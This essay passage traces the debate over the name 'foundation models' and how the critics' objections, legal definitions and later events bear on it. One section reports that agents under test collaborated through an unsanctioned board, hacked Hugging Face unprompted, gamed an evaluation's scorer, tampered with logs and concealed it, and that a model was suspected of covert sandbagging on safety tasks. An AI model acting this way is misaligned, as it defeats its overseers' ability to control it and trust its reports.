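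Schaeffer concluded that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." His result does make forecasting look more feasible than Steinhardt feared. It is less reassuring about the harms themselves, because causing harm, like passing an exact-match test, often requires getting every step right. A model that gets nine of a cyberattack's ten steps right may achieve nothing, while a slightly better model may succeed. Predicting that change requires measuring performance on the separate steps beforehand.

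### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

Less than five years after Steinhardt's commentary, AI agents carried out a serious cyberattack without anyone telling them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skills, with each agent in its own sandbox meant to isolate it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation scored them.

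In a 2026 post, Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. Many agents wrote that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

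Steinhardt was right to expect both hacking and deception, but he had discussed hacking as a capability people would misuse, and here the agents hacked unprompted. They also tried to fool a program rather than a human rater. The incentive was much as he had described, since a false result would earn the same score as a real one.

OpenAI's experience with another test that summer supports Steinhardt's warning about surprises, but less clearly his warning about inertia. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that staff using a long-running model had encountered failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It could act quickly partly because only its own staff were using the model.

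GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, was a more ambiguous case. OpenAI's tests suggested that it was better aligned than earlier models. But according to the news site Transformer, the company also wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

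If Williams is right, Astra has been deceiving people, which would be closer to Steinhardt's forecast than the attack on the scoring program was. The motive would fit the forecast less well, because Steinhardt expected training on human ratings to make deception attractive, and a model that quietly does poor work on tasks it dislikes is not trying to earn a better rating. OpenAI doubts that it could catch such behaviour, so a test that found none would not prove Williams wrong.

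## Why did critics reject the name "foundation models"?

Researchers already had several names for GPT-3 and similar models when the Stanford group began looking for one, and Bommasani and Liang explained why none of them was suitable. "Large language model" left out models of images, code and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after the first stage of training. Most of the existing names also didn't convey how carefully the group thought people should build these models.

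The group then considered new names, including "base model", "inframodel", "platform model", "polymodel", "pluripotent model" and "universal model". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* explains two of the rejections. "General-purpose model" conveyed that a model could do many tasks, but not that it was unfinished and needed adaptation. "Task-agnostic model" described the training, but not its consequences for the products that followed. After several weeks of debate, the centre held a tournament between the names, with input from everyone. "Foundation model" won, though Bommasani and Liang admitted that it was not everyone's favourite.

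The people who coined the term liked the word "foundation" because a foundation is laid first and is of little use until something is built on it. They also liked that a foundation has to bear weight, which gives people good reason to inspect it. One of them gave a less modest reason in an account published by the company Snorkel AI, saying that "language model" had "undersold the potential of these models". Critics suspected that the new name exaggerated that potential.

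### "Castles in the air"

Jitendra Malik, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, attacked the name on a panel on the workshop's first day. He said the models were "castles in the air" and had "no foundations whatsoever". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis quoted him in their critique, *Has AI found a new Foundation?* Malik set out his reasons in a written *Response on "Foundation Models"*.

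Malik objected to the suggestion that large language models could be a foundation for AI research as a whole, as people had earlier claimed of logic and deep learning. He acknowledged that the Stanford researchers might not have intended so strong a claim. He did not object to the method itself. In 2014 his own group had fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to detect objects.

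Malik's main reason came from cognitive science. He shares the view that intelligence develops as an agent perceives and acts in an environment, and that a child learns language as part of a physical and social world. He thought AI needed perception, action, common-sense physics and some grasp of other minds, though it did not have to copy a baby's development. The language models had words without any of this, so he considered them useful but ungrounded.

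Malik also made an argument about research strategy that does not depend on what the models understand. In more than forty years in AI, he had seen the field concentrate too heavily on whatever approach was current and overlook the next big idea. It made sense for Google, Facebook and Microsoft to invest in language models, he wrote, but universities should pursue a range of approaches.

Marcus and Davis compared the models with the foundations that programmers already have. Someone who writes a word processor can rely on the operating system to store a file and fetch it again, with almost no failures. They listed seven things that a foundation for general intelligence would need:

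- a running model of the world, such as what is in the house or what has happened so far in a story
- knowledge it can reuse, so that "Most people in Warsaw speak Polish" helps it guess which language Lech from Warsaw speaks
- an understanding of how the things it identifies relate to one another
- compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole phrase means from its parts
- common sense about time, space, causes and people
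- the ability to reason from what it knows
- the ability to represent and reason about human values.

The critics pointed to failures in existing models. They gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger's finding that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

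Bommasani and Liang replied that they had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because, to them, "foundational" implied that the models supplied fundamental principles. A foundation could be shaky, and they thought the existing models were shaky foundations. They denied that foundation models alone were the foundation of AI.

On reliability, this is a fair answer, since a model can serve as a foundation even if it is unreliable. It is a weaker answer to Malik, because the Stanford report had called foundation models "a general paradigm of AI", which gave him some grounds for reading the name as he did. The distinction between "foundation" and "foundational" was also too fine for a public label. Bommasani and Liang themselves noted that many people found "foundational model" more natural to say.

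They also replied that models could, and increasingly should, be grounded in more than text. They cited CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text, and MERLOT, which had learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. But Malik had asked for action as well as perception, and a model can learn from videos without handling any objects. Their third example, PIGLeT, came closer to this because it joined a language model to a neural network that modelled physical dynamics.

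### What later models could settle

Some of this argument was about what the models could do, and later developments have tested it. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases. For example, they said, Apple's Siri could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner by looking up the exchange rate and multiplying, but it was not obvious how to get a foundation model to do the same.

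By 2026 this request was easy to meet. Models routinely search the web, query databases and write and run their own code. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, and computers have checked several of the proofs. Marcus and Davis were badly wrong about where the approach could lead when they saw "no good reason, beyond mere hope" to expect foundation models to reason reliably from one point to another.

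The critics can still claim some support from how this happened, because they had doubted that the models could match specialised systems "on their own" and had called for reliable ways of combining statistics with reasoning and knowledge. A model that sends a sum to a calculator gets its reliability from the calculator. Similarly, much of the certainty in a machine-checked proof comes from the proof checker, a program that verifies every step, even when the model found the argument. But Bommasani and Liang could cite the same evidence, because they had described a foundation model as only one component of an AI system.

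The last item on the list, human values, has turned out differently. Current models can discuss values at length, so they probably meet the requirement as Marcus and Davis worded it. But many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, then continued anyway. Marcus and Davis had said that in the end it all came down to trust, and being able to reason about values did not make these agents trustworthy.

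Davis told Tech Monitor that GPT-3 did not really understand, and Percy Liang largely agreed. But Liang expected models that would "take longer and longer for us to figure out that they don't understand". That forecast has held up better than most. People who think the models of 2026 do understand can accept that judging a model's understanding takes longer now, while rejecting Liang's premise that the models don't understand. Benchmarks won't resolve that disagreement.

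Capabilities can't settle Malik's point about research strategy either. Emily Bender, the "Stochastic Parrots" co-author, complained on Twitter that overpromising about language models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Davis told Tech Monitor that it was already hard to publish a paper that was not based on a language model. Bommasani and Liang answered that attention to foundation models need not displace other research. They said that members of the centre also did unrelated or even contradictory research, and that a foundation model might make fast guesses for slower, more structured methods to check.

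That shows the ideas are compatible, but researchers also compete for money, students and journal space. Large models have succeeded, but their success doesn't show what the neglected approaches would have produced with the same resources.

### Whittaker's charge of erasure

Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute objected mainly that the new name would obscure the history associated with the old one. She told Emerging Tech Brew that the models were already called large language models and that the new name "constitutes an attempt at erasure". She said that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history, which included Timnit Gebru's dismissal from Google.

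Whittaker made a broader case in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that the technology industry's dominance of AI research put critical researchers in a treacherous position, both inside and outside universities, and that the public could lose knowledge about AI's harms when it most needed it. If she was right, a respected university could help erase earlier criticism without intending to, just by making a fresh start in an area where others had already suffered for their criticism.

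Bommasani and Liang's largest concession was that the new term might lessen or even erase relevant history and critique. But they did not think this justified calling a model of proteins a language model, and they wanted writers to include the history whenever they used the new name. They also argued that the name made the old criticisms more serious, because a fault in a foundation affects everything built on it.

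The term's defenders were right that it covered more than language models. Emerging Tech Brew corrected an article that had implied all foundation models were language models. But language models made up most of the class, as the corrected article noted, and were the ones people were arguing about. The wider term, though accurate, could draw attention away from language models and their history.

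Whittaker's prediction about searches was too gloomy. The article that carried her warning had "foundation models" in its headline and also discussed Gebru. Critics adopted the new term while repeating their old objections. Anne Washington's report *Fragile Foundations* (2025), on poor data, harmful business models and the cost of computing, used Stanford's metaphor to criticize the models. The old name also remained in use. But none of this answers Whittaker's wider case about industry's power over research, which doesn't depend on what the models are called. The AI Now Institute's later report *Artificial Power* cites her article in arguing that a few dominant firms have shaped the whole field.

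### Was "Don't" a possible answer?

Bender asked on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, called the name a "brilliant" PR stunt because it presupposed that very large language models were an inevitable part of any future for AI.

Deb Raji, who studies the auditing of AI systems, suggested "large base models" instead. This name kept the idea that people build on the models but implied less strongly that they were solid. The centre had itself considered the plainer "base model". Some people also saw "foundation models" as an attempt by Stanford to claim the field for itself. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by 'Foundation Models'* quoted the jibe "Leave it to Stanford to claim they have the foundation!", though it attributed some of the hostility to professional envy.

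In their reply, Bommasani and Liang wrote that the current trajectory was "not inevitable". Developers could, for example, stop scraping data indiscriminately and respect the rights of the people it described. Bommasani later told the CS224U Podcast that "inevitable" was an odd word for "things that already exist". His interviewer, Christopher Potts, described the report's view as "this is inevitable because they exist", and said that the good the models had done might be reason enough to keep them despite some harms.

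Potts's version shows what is missing from the reply, since asbestos already existed when governments banned it. A few companies had trained such models, but that did not oblige anyone to train larger ones or to put them in a particular product. The report did allow for some refusals. It distinguished research from deployment and called for warning labels on research models that were unfit to deploy. But Bender had asked whether to build the models, and Bommasani and Liang answered a question about how to build them.

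Bommasani also complained on the podcast that very few critics engaged with the report's text. One exception was *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), in which Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio of Microsoft Research examined the report's chapter on education. That chapter had presented the models as a way to reach all learners at scale.

Blodgett and Madaio compared that promise to earlier ones about radio, television and, most recently, free online university courses. Most people who used and completed those courses were already well educated and lived in richer countries. They also worried about the training data that the report suggested. Feedback from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, is not necessarily good teaching, and the forum's culture often drives away novices and women. Project Gutenberg's books are largely in English. A model trained on such sources and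 then used to mark essays might push pupils towards the dominant dialect and style.

They also noticed that the chapter used "understanding" for three things: a student's grasp of a subject, a model's grasp of that subject, and a model's grasp of teaching and students. A teacher who read these as the same thing might trust the model too much. Teachers would also have little say in the important decisions, because those are made early, when a company chooses the data and trains the model.

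The comparison with online courses is imperfect, since a recorded lecture is the same for everyone while a language model can respond to each pupil. But that difference does not settle who decides what the model learns. Blodgett and Madaio asked whether anyone should develop educational technology at all. This is Bender's question applied to education, where a school or a ministry could answer it. Bommasani and Liang's reply mentions education and students only in lists.

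### The name in law and research

European legislators tried the term and then dropped it. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated systems according to their intended purpose, which worked poorly for models with many purposes. Member states' governments first worked on rules for "general-purpose AI". The European Parliament then introduced "foundation model" into the text in June 2023, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The version that Parliament approved in March 2024 uses "general-purpose AI models" instead, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains.

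EU legislators wanted a generic term that would still fit if the technology changed, a Commission official said in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. So they chose almost exactly the name that Stanford had rejected because it didn't show that the models were unfinished. Regulators may care more about what a model can do. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) concluded that even a definition of "foundation model" should rest on general-purpose capabilities, measured in a standard way. Legislators kept their term when they agreed to amend the Act in May 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026).

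In the United States, by contrast, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the category of "dual-use foundation model". Its definition began much like Stanford's, but a model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easily made to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BERT fell far short of these requirements, yet the Center for Democracy and Technology, using Stanford's broader sense, listed it among the "open foundation models" in its comments to a 2024 government consultation on open models (CDT, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

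The term returned to American law that September, when California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, the law's definition of a foundation model resembles Stanford's but adds that developers must have designed the model for "generality of output". As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the law's main duties apply to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

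The name is now common among researchers, and some of the distinctions behind it have faded. Stanford HAI's *What are Foundation Models?* now says that the term emphasises scale, typically billions of parameters, although the original definition set no minimum. It also calls such a model a "single, multipurpose base", which combines two of the names that lost the tournament. In a March 2026 talk, *A framework for debugging foundation models*, Randy Goebel described foundation models as essentially "pre-trained, general-purpose models" and called an example of something going wrong an "LLM error".
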